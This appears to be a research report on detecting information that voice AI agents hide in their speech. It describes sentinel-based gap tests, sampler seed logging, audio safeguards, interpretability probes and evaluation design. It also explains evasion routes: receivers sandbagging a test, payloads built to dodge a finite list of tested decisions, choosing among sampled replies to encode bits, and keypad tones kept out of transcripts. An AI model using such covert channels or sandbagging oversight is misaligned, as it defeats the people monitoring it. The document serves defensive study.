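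| How the summary signalled nationality | Sentinel accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 48% | 52 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 66% | 34 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 73% | 28 |
| Active or passive voice | 74% | 27 |
| A neutral summary, or a sceptical one with invented risk categories | 52% | 48 |
| Education and occupation described favourably or unfavourably | 72% | 28 |

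Rounding explains the one-point mismatches in two rows.

A sentinel that can use the financial facts but can't read the code should show a gap of about 30 points. The 52-point gap for headings is larger because the encoded summaries were also long, analytical and full of hedging, while the sentinel had trained on short bulleted lists. It tended to accept applicants described in this unfamiliar style, whatever their finances. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%.

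That reduces the gap to about 35 points, so roughly a third of the apparent secrecy came from the sentinel's trouble with the style. Rewriting seems to have helped the sentinel use financial facts that were never hidden, and it probably didn't reveal the code.

An overseer could easily make the same mistake with speech. A sentinel trained on one voice may struggle with another voice's accent or pace, and its poor decisions would look like evidence of a code. A sentinel that does much worse than usual is a warning sign of this mistake, because a code it can't read should normally leave its accuracy near the level it reaches on ordinary audio.

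The sceptical summaries are an exception, because rewriting them didn't help. They included worries about credit history and collateral that had no basis in the application. Anwar and colleagues conclude that this material misled the sentinel, while the receiver ignored it. The 48-point gap therefore reflects misinformation as well as hidden information.

### Ordinary expression

In another version of the loan task, the researchers trained a model to write positively about Welsh applicants, whom the lender now always accepted, and negatively about English ones. The receiver and the sentinel both predicted 88% of decisions correctly from these summaries. The sentinel had started from a lower baseline, so it gained about twice as much as the receiver, giving a normalised gap of −1. The tone carried information about the decision, but any capable reader could use it, so by this definition it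 wasn't steganography.

Sarcasm and hesitation in a voice can also help the receiver. If a sentinel that understands prosody benefits as much as the receiver, ordinary expression is a good explanation for the receiver's improvement.

The information can still be harmful without a gap, since the tone of the summaries still reflected nationality. A gap may also appear with more training. Anwar and colleagues adapted the task from work by Farquhar and colleagues, whose model first used a tone that anyone could read and then developed a private code after much more training.

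Building a sentinel that makes full use of prosody is difficult. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants in 480 scenarios where a user has preferences they haven't mentioned. For example, a user might respond to a suggested flight with a hesitant "That could work", which should prompt the assistant to ask more questions. On average, two audio models ended with the best option in 14.3% of conversations when given only the transcript, and in 15.1% when given the audio too. They succeeded in 39.6% when they first noted whether the user's voice suggested an unresolved concern, then used that note with the transcript.

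If an overseer used the audio-and-transcript setup as the sentinel and the note-writing setup as the receiver, the sentinel would gain 0.8 points and the receiver 25.3. The normalised gap would be 0.97, even though there was no code. An overseer should therefore let the sentinel describe the voice in words before it decides.

Some of the improvement probably did not come from the voice. In a related test, Liu and colleagues gave text models labels saying whether the user still had a concern. Correct labels raised the success rate from 34.8% to 68.1%, but labelling every turn as unresolved raised it to 53.3%. A label that simply encouraged the assistant to keep asking therefore produced more than half of the gain. To avoid this problem, the overseer should give the receiver and the sentinel the same instructions.

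Training a sentinel would probably work better than prompting it. Yadavalli and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their classifiers, because a poor classifier underestimates how much information a signal contains. An overseer could similarly train a sentinel on trusted voices to use stress, pauses and emotion. Training it on the suspect audio with the right answers might teach it the code.

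### A possible test for speech

An overseer would need to do more than watch the agents. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* that messages and the receiver's actions can have exactly the expected statistics while leaking a private bit. An auditor can't rule out such a leak without trusted records of the private information behind each message.

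An untested alternative is to change the audio and see whether the listening agent's decisions change. The overseer would take recorded calls between two agents and make a second version of each by transcribing the speech and having a new voice read it. The listening agent would hear the two versions in separate runs, with its memory reset in between, and make its decisions in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they have no real effects. A sentinel would also hear both versions and make decisions under the same conditions.

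The re-spoken audio provides the baseline, so each listener's gain measures what the original voice adds to the words. Suppose the agents have to decide whether to approve refunds, and both are right 50% of the time with the re-spoken audio. With the original audio, the receiver is right 80% of the time and the sentinel 57%. The gap is

$$\Delta = (80 - 50) - (57 - 50) = 23 \text{ percentage points},$$

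and the normalised gap is $23/30 \approx 0.77$.

The sentinel's seven-point gain probably comes from ordinary expression. The other 23 points of the receiver's gain could come from a code, or from the receiver being better at interpreting expression or more familiar with the voice. If a better-trained sentinel reached 78%, the gap would shrink to two points and the normalised gap to 0.07, leaving little for a code to explain. If several capable sentinels stayed near 57%, a code would be much more likely.

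The overseer would need many test cases. With 100 independent decisions in each of the four conditions, the margin of error on the 23-point gap would be about 19 points. With 1,000, it would be about six. The test cases also have to be ones where the words alone don't determine the right decision. When users in Liu and colleagues' study stated their preferences aloud, adding audio to the transcript didn't improve average success, which fell slightly from 52.3% to 49.8%.

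The sentinel is necessary because a change in the receiver's performance is hard to interpret by itself. Anwar and colleagues found this when they paraphrased the loan summaries to remove the codes. After a mild paraphrase, the receiver was still at least 84% accurate with five of the six codes. A more aggressive paraphrase disrupted all four codes based on formatting or wording, but it also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries they checked. In one, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses.

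Re-speaking also loses some expression and accuracy, but these losses should affect the sentinel too, so subtracting the sentinel's gain would cancel much of their effect. The test would miss any code in the words, because re-speaking preserves them. The overseer would have to look for such a code separately, by comparing how much the transcript helps each listener.

The sentinel shouldn't be a copy of the receiver, because a copy would share any code stored in the receiver's weights and the gap would disappear. Even a related model may be able to read some of the hidden content, which would shrink the gap. When Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, possibly because the GPT-4.1 sentinels could partly read the cipher. An earlier version of the receiver would be a reasonable sentinel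 if the overseer had good reason to trust it.

### When the listener's behaviour reveals nothing

The overseer has to test a decision that depends on the hidden information. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues encoded written reasoning with Rot13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet but leaves numbers unchanged. The sentinel could still use the numbers to answer mathematics and science questions, so the gap was close to zero. When the task was to spot remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode", the gap rose sharply as the researchers encoded more of the text.

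Similarly, if one voice agent secretly told another about a customer's illness, a test that checks only the second agent's refund decisions might find nothing. Testing more decisions makes evasion harder, but Anwar and colleagues proved that for any finite list of decisions, some hidden message can evade the test. Such a message has to be useless for every decision on the list, so a list that covers the most harmful decisions would still be valuable. A provider's watermark normally won't cause a false alarm, because the test detects only information that helps the listener make the tested decisions.

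During the test, the receiver also needs the information it would have in real use. For example, a sender could scramble a yes-or-no answer with a random bit stored in one of the receiver's files. The receiver can recover the answer every time if it has that file, but if the test leaves the file out, the bit hidden in the audio doesn't help and the test shows no gap.

A test can also miss hidden content that the listener doesn't use until later. If an agent hears a password in January and uses it in March, a test that ends with the call will show no improvement. An overseer could carry the agent's memory into simulated later sessions, but would still have to guess what would prompt the agent to use the password.

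A receiver that suspects a test could deliberately perform badly (sandbagging). In the refund example, it would need to be right about 57% of the time to match the sentinel. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is difficult if the receiver doesn't know which sentinel the overseer is using, and that ignoring the signal altogether would look suspicious. Ignoring it would be less suspicious in speech, because voice models often ignore prosody anyway.

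Human receivers are much harder to test. An overseer can't erase a person's memory of a call and replay the call in another voice, and someone who knows the code has a strong reason to behave normally in an experiment. A person's decisions after a real call might provide some evidence, but many other things influence them.

People are better suited to being sentinels. In Liu and colleagues' study, human listeners correctly judged in 92% of clips whether the speaker had an unresolved concern, so people could provide a useful check on ordinary expression. But they can't hear much of the spectral detail. If a receiver used that detail, there would be a gap between it and the human sentinels whether or not anyone had deliberately hidden a message there.

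The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden message is, not how long it is. One hidden bit that settles a yes-or-no decision can raise the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 100%, while thousands of irrelevant bits don't change it. The method is therefore promising for slow channels such as pause lengths, but only if the sender uses them repeatedly.

If one call in 1,000 contains a useful bit, the receiver's average accuracy rises by only 0.05 percentage points. Even if the overseer tests that call, a correct decision is weak evidence of hidden content, because a sentinel that guessed would also be right half the time. This method is therefore unlikely to catch a sender who needs to pass on only one answer, however important the answer is.

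## What would oversight of speaking agents need?

Companies already check the audio of AI speech, but mostly for imitated voices and harmful content. To catch hidden data, an overseer would need to check several stages of a call, from the random numbers that shape the speech to the recording kept afterwards.

### What existing audio safeguards look for

During testing in 2024, OpenAI found that its speech model GPT-4o occasionally started imitating the user's voice. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a classifier that checked the audio as the model generated it and blocked the output if the voice didn't match the approved one. In the test, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms were correct in English and 95% in other languages.

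The test samples were other preset voices, clips in which the model copied a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people. They didn't include hidden payloads, and a payload that left the voice sounding the same would probably have passed. OpenAI checked for harmful content using transcripts, although it acknowledges in the card that generated audio can contain things text doesn't capture, such as background noise and sound effects.

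Newer documentation describes broader checks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), software checks both the user's speech and the model's during the conversation, and can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. Testers tried child-like voices, impersonation, scams and audio-specific perturbations, among other things. The card doesn't specify whether the live checks use the sound or only a transcript, and it doesn't mention hidden payloads.

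Many developers disclose less than this. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documentation of 38 models that take spoken input and follow open-ended instructions. Only 11 had documentation that described a safety evaluation and named the languages it covered, and three more had documentation that discussed safety without naming the languages. The review covered harmful and unfair responses, which are much more familiar risks than hidden data.

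AudioGuard (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) is probably the most detailed published safeguard that uses sound as well as words. It runs two programs side by side. SoundGuard examines the waveform for sounds such as gunfire, a child's voice or a celebrity's voice. ContentGuard transcribes the speech with Whisper and checks the text for risks such as fraud or misinformation.

Each program gives a score for every risk it covers, and rules combine the scores. A rule $r$ applies when

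$$\left(\bigwedge_{k \in S_r} s_k \ge \tau_k\right) \wedge \left(\bigwedge_{\ell \in C_r} c_\ell \ge \tau_\ell\right),$$

where $s_k$ and $c_\ell$ are sound and content scores, $S_r$ and $C_r$ are the risks that the rule covers, and each $\tau$ is a threshold. In other words, every score in the rule has to reach its threshold. One rule might block misinformation in a public figure's voice, even if neither the voice nor the words would be blocked separately.

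Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general audio models prompted to judge safety. An answer normally counted as correct only if it was right about both the sound and the words. The table shows average accuracy over seven test sets, accuracy on one set that combines risky voices with risky words, and time per recording.

| System | Average accuracy | Risky voices and words | Seconds per recording |
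|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 0.871 | 0.832 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.740 | 0.357 | 3.2 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.672 | 0.289 | 2.5 |

The exact figures need some caution. On one test set, AudioGuard's accuracy was 0.890 overall but 0.790 on sound alone, which shouldn't be possible on the same recordings if an overall success requires getting the sound right. AudioGuard also had the advantage of being trained on the researchers' own risk categories. Its times were measured on a local processor, while the two commercial models' times include network delay.

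None of the seven sets tested for hidden payloads. One contained adversarial changes to the waveform, but these were attacks on a listening model, not messages for a receiver to decode. SoundGuard also builds on a network trained to tell speakers apart, which may discard the fine detail where a payload would be. The design is still useful because an overseer could add a payload detector as another sound score without rebuilding the rest.

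### Following one phone call

Suppose a clinic's voice agent makes a five-minute call to a pharmacy's agent to renew a patient's prescription. The clinic's speech model generates each reply on a server. A media gateway, which connects internet audio to the telephone network, passes the reply to the phone line, and a second gateway delivers it to the pharmacy's agent. The table lists what the clinic and the pharmacy would need for oversight along this route.

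| Requirement | Hidden content it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and record the sampler's random numbers | Payloads planted through the sampler | Provider's cooperation; little storage | Researchers have matched text to its seed, but not speech |
| Record the delivered audio | Generation faults; also supplies the audio for later checks | Storage and privacy | Developers' reports of logs that differ from the sound |
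| Transcribe it independently | Plain speech missing from the log | Delay if done live; privacy | Good for ordinary words, weaker for single digits and names |
| Compare with the model's text | Generation faults | Staff time to review differences | Large gaps between text and speech in one tested model |
| Keep baseline samples for each model version | Planted payloads; learned codes only if the reference is trusted | New samples after every change | Detectors do well on familiar audio and methods, often badly on others |
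| Register permitted watermarks and keys | Watermarks mistaken for payloads, and the reverse | Upkeep, and a risk that keys leak | Untested |
| Clean the audio at trust boundaries | Data from any origin that is in the sound | Delay and lost expression | Strong for some watermarks; re-speaking untested |

#### The random numbers

The sampler's random numbers should come from a long secret seed that the people running the voice model can't choose. A trusted part of the server could draw the seed before each call and log it. A 256-bit seed is 32 bytes. At Moshi's rate of 1,100 bits a second, the audio tokens for five minutes of speech are about 41 kilobytes.

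An auditor could then feed the recorded input and tokens back through the model and recompute the probabilities at each step. Each random number should fall within the segment for the token the model produced. Frequent mismatches would suggest that someone had used different numbers. A few might come from small rounding differences between processors, which can move the edge of a segment. If the model also turns random noise into sound at a later stage, that noise has to come from the recorded seed too.

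An intruder could get around this by choosing among finished replies instead of altering the random numbers. If the server generates 16 versions of a reply and the intruder delivers the one that encodes the next part of the message, each choice carries $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, so a four-digit code takes four replies. The log therefore has to include discarded versions, and the server shouldn't generate a new version without recording why.

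The clinic probably can't do any of this itself if it rents the model from a provider, so it would depend on the provider or an outside auditor. It can more easily limit what the agent can access. According to OpenAI, the GPT-Live models couldn't execute code at launch, which would make it difficult for one to replace its own sampler. But they can pass work to other models, so an overseer would need to check those models' access as well.

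The replay wouldn't expose a learned code, because it would reproduce the same skewed probabilities and find nothing wrong.

#### The delivered audio

The best place to record is as close as possible to the pharmacy's agent. *Telephony and Real-Time Transport for Voice Agents*, a guide from the speech software company Picovoice, explains that ordinary phone calls use the G.711 codec at 64 kilobits a second. A recording from the far end of the line sounds worse than the original but can still contain everything the receiving agent hears.

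Five minutes of G.711 audio takes up 2.4 megabytes in each direction, so recording both sides of a million such calls would take 4.8 terabytes, which most large companies can afford to store. Compressing the recordings further could save money but might erase the traces that a detector needs. The gateway should also save the original packets and their arrival times, because some schemes for hiding data in phone calls put it in packets that an ordinary phone discards.

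Keypad tones need a log too. Picovoice advises developers to route them outside the speech system so that they don't end up in transcripts. That is sensible for a phone menu, but an agent that can send tones could then pass on a four-digit code without it appearing in the transcript.

Picovoice also says every piece of audio needs to carry its call's identifier, because otherwise sound can end up in the wrong call. An overseer who pools alerts by sender would then blame the wrong sender.

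Privacy is likely to be a bigger problem than storage. A prescription call contains health information, and the overseer would need to keep the full recording to look for a hidden message that may not exist. One compromise is to delete full recordings after a few weeks unless a check has flagged them. Shorter retention protects patients but makes it harder to investigate a message that the receiver uses months later.

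#### Transcription and comparison

An independent recogniser can transcribe the recording after the call without adding delay. Picovoice warns that recognisers tested on clean 16-kilohertz recordings do worse on phone audio, partly because it loses some consonant sounds above 4,000 hertz. The clinic should therefore measure its recogniser's errors on real phone calls. Running the recogniser on the clinic's own machines would avoid sending patients' details to another company.

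The clinic then compares this transcript with the model's own text. Software can ignore small differences in spelling or punctuation and send the rest to a person, starting with missing sentences and differences in names or numbers.

Live checks are harder because people notice delays. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o took 0.32 seconds to reply on average. If each reply had to wait for a check that took 1.4 seconds, as AudioGuard's did, the average would rise to about 1.7 seconds. The clinic could instead let the conversation continue and delay the action. For example, the agents could finish talking about the prescription, but the pharmacy wouldn't dispense it until the transcripts matched.

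#### Baselines and watermarks

The provider's clean samples of each model version and voice should pass through the same phone codecs as real calls. These samples would go out of date quickly. GPT-Live-1 launched in ChatGPT on 8 July 2026, and Plus and Pro subscribers had GPT-Live-1.1 by 15 October, 99 days later, according to *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI also offers developers custom voices, according to its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. These make the problem worse because, if only one customer uses a voice, no other customer's calls are available for comparison.

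The audio can also change while the model's name stays the same. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that supported GPT-Live audio has carried the SynthID watermark since 31 July. A baseline recorded earlier in July would lack the watermark, so a sensitive detector might flag every later call.

A register of permitted watermarks would help explain such alerts. For each mark, it should list the owner, the start date, the number of bits, who chooses them and how to verify them. An alert would be less worrying if a registered mark accounted for it and the mark's bits had their expected values.

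Sharing a secret key with every overseer would make it easier for someone to steal the key and forge or remove the watermark. OpenAI avoids some of this risk by offering a public verification tool that other software can also use. It is unclear how reliably the tool works on audio sent over a phone line, and a valid SynthID watermark wouldn't rule out a second, hidden payload in the same recording.

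#### Cleaning between organisations

The pharmacy doesn't control the clinic's provider, so its own gateway is a trust boundary, where audio enters from a system it can't check. The pharmacy should clean the audio there before passing it to its agent.

Transcribing the speech and reading it out in a new voice would add some delay. Picovoice says its text-to-speech software starts speaking 106 milliseconds after receiving the first text, so transcription would probably add more delay than speech synthesis. The guide notes that every conversion between audio formats adds delay and creates another way for the call to fail, so one thorough treatment is better than several weak ones.

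The pharmacy's agent doesn't need to hear the clinic's agent sound cheerful, so it loses little from this treatment. But if it only needs the words, the transcript doesn't have to be read aloud.

### When to send text instead

When no person is on the line, two agents should usually exchange text. Text needs no speech recognition, avoids misheard digits and has no audio in which to hide data. The agents can still hide data in their choice of words, so a form with fixed fields is safer than free conversation.

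For example, suppose the clinic's form offers 2,000 medicines, eight doses and 30 collection days. There are 480,000 ways to fill it in, so one form can carry at most

$$\log_2(2{,}000 \times 8 \times 30) \approx 18.9 \text{ bits}.$$

The pharmacy can check the medicine and dose against the patient's prescription, so the collection day is the only field that could carry hidden information, and it could carry 4.9 bits. If the pharmacy's software chooses the day, the agent can't use that field either. By comparison, the words of a five-minute reply could carry about 2,700 hidden bits at the earlier estimate of nine bits a second. The timing of the form could still carry a signal, but sending forms at fixed times would prevent this.

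Voice systems already use text links for some work. GPT-Live can pass a task to another model and keep talking while it waits, so the other model could send the form directly to the pharmacy's system. An overseer should log the text link as well, since the voice conversation may include only part of what the agents exchange.

The telephone remains useful because anyone with a phone number can answer it, including a small pharmacy without suitable software. Two agents that discover they are both AI could switch to an agreed text link, but only if the overseer can read it. Otherwise they would repeat the GibberLink problem, where most of the exchange happened after the voice call ended.

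The argument for keeping speech is much stronger when a person is listening. Someone receiving bad test results may need a gentle voice, and pauses help a listener follow a list of instructions. Flattening the delivery of every call would harm many patients to block a channel that nobody has yet observed a deployed model using on its own.

A neural codec would be a reasonable compromise, because it removes many inaudible payloads and keeps most of the voice's expression. The remaining pauses and stresses could still encode information slowly, and the person could also be using software to decode the call. That risk seems acceptable for most patients, but a bank or a government office handling secrets might decide differently.

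Some calls have both a human and an AI listener, such as a patient and a pharmacy's agent. Software could play the first agent's original voice to the patient and give the pharmacy's agent only a transcript. Picovoice already recommends keeping audio streams strictly separate when an AI assists a person on a call, so the gateway may not need much redesign. The pharmacy's agent would miss the patient's tone unless it received the patient's audio separately, which would be safe as long as the patient's microphone didn't also pick up the first agent's voice.

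### Reading the model's internal activity

Every check so far examines the model's inputs or outputs. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity might catch a learned code even if the overseer doesn't know what it sounds like. The model has to represent the secret somewhere before it can convey it in speech, so the monitor could look for the secret, or for an intention to hide it.

This approach is becoming more important for text models too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the AI company Anthropic worries that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will become less useful, because models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate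 internal activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. It uses two copies of the language model. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. When used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

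The tool resembles the voice converter that hid details for its partner network, because its training rewards a description for being useful to the second model and doesn't directly reward it for being clear or accurate to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were informative anyway, and they confirmed their audit findings with other methods. Even so, the two models could in principle develop a private code. An overseer could test for one with the steganographic gap, using an outside model as the sentinel.

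Probes are a simpler option. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect in real time when a model is reward hacking, or earning a high score by cheating at its task. A similar probe for information hidden in speech would need examples, which researchers could create by training a voice model to send known secrets through its pauses or codec tokens. They could then compare the model's internal activity with that of an honest copy. It is unclear whether the probe would recognise a code that another model had learned by itself.

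The monitor would also have to read the right part of the system. In Qwen3.5-Omni, the secret might be easiest to find in the Thinker, but the overseer would have to check the Talker to see whether the secret affected the voice. The overseer would need evidence that changing the secret changes the sound. Finding the secret in the Thinker isn't enough, because the clinic's agent has good reasons to know a patient's diagnosis while discussing something else.

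Internal monitors can't catch a payload that someone plants after the model has calculated its probabilities, because the model's activity may look normal at that point. The model might react in later steps to the tokens that encode the payload, but those tokens look like ordinary random choices. These monitors also require access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have. They would therefore complement the sampler checks but couldn't replace them.

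### A useful test of the defences

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. A good test of monitoring for information hidden in speech would start with known payloads in audio from current models, at rates such as 0.5, 4, 100 and 1,000 bits a second. These are roughly the rates of pause codes, syllable-length codes, a strong watermark and telephone codec methods, respectively. The test should include payloads encoded in the sampler's choices as well as payloads added by editing finished audio.

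All of this audio should pass through realistic phone connections. Picovoice explains that G.711 has two versions, one used in North America and Japan and the other elsewhere, while browser calls normally use Opus. The test should include all three, along with late and missing packets. After each connection, a receiver with the key should try to read the message. If it can't, the connection has already stopped the message, and missing it shouldn't count against the detector.

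To measure how well the detector handles unfamiliar hiding methods, the researchers could train it on all but one family of methods, test it on the omitted family, and repeat this for each family. They should do the same with voices and model versions. They should also give a separate team full details of the detector and the cleaning software, and ask it to design a payload that gets past both.

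The clean audio should be chosen as carefully as the payloads. Kang and colleagues included many harmless recordings that sound suspicious, such as news reports about dangerous subjects. For hidden data, the equivalent would be recordings with laughter, stammers, long pauses, poor connections or registered watermarks. The samples should also include several languages. GPT-4o's voice classifier cut off more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English, and most of the safety evaluations that Savoldi and colleagues found covered only English.

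The test also has to be large enough to measure false alarms. If a detector raises none in $n$ independent clean calls, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. In the earlier example of a million calls, the rate had to be below one in 105,000 for half of the alerts to be real. To show that, a detector would have to raise no false alarms in about 315,000 clean calls. At one minute each, that is 5,250 hours of speech, or about 151 gigabytes in G.711.

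A provider could generate that much speech, but the calls wouldn't be independent if they all used one voice. A smaller test of 3,000 clean calls could show, at best, that the false alarm rate is below about one in 1,000. A million calls could then still produce up to about 1,000 false alarms. That may be manageable if software does the next check, but not if a person has to listen to each recording.

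For each hiding method, rate and phone codec, the researchers should report how many bits the receiver recovered, how many payloads the detector caught and how many false alarms it raised. They should also run the cleaning software on the same calls and measure how many bits remain, how many words change, how long the cleaning takes and how natural the voice sounds to people. A single average could look good even if the detector missed every pause code, as long as it caught every payload in the waveform and most of the test payloads were there.

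Outside researchers could run most of this test on open speech models. For hosted models, they would need providers to supply clean samples, sampler records and watermark details, and to agree not to train their detectors on the hiding methods reserved for the test.
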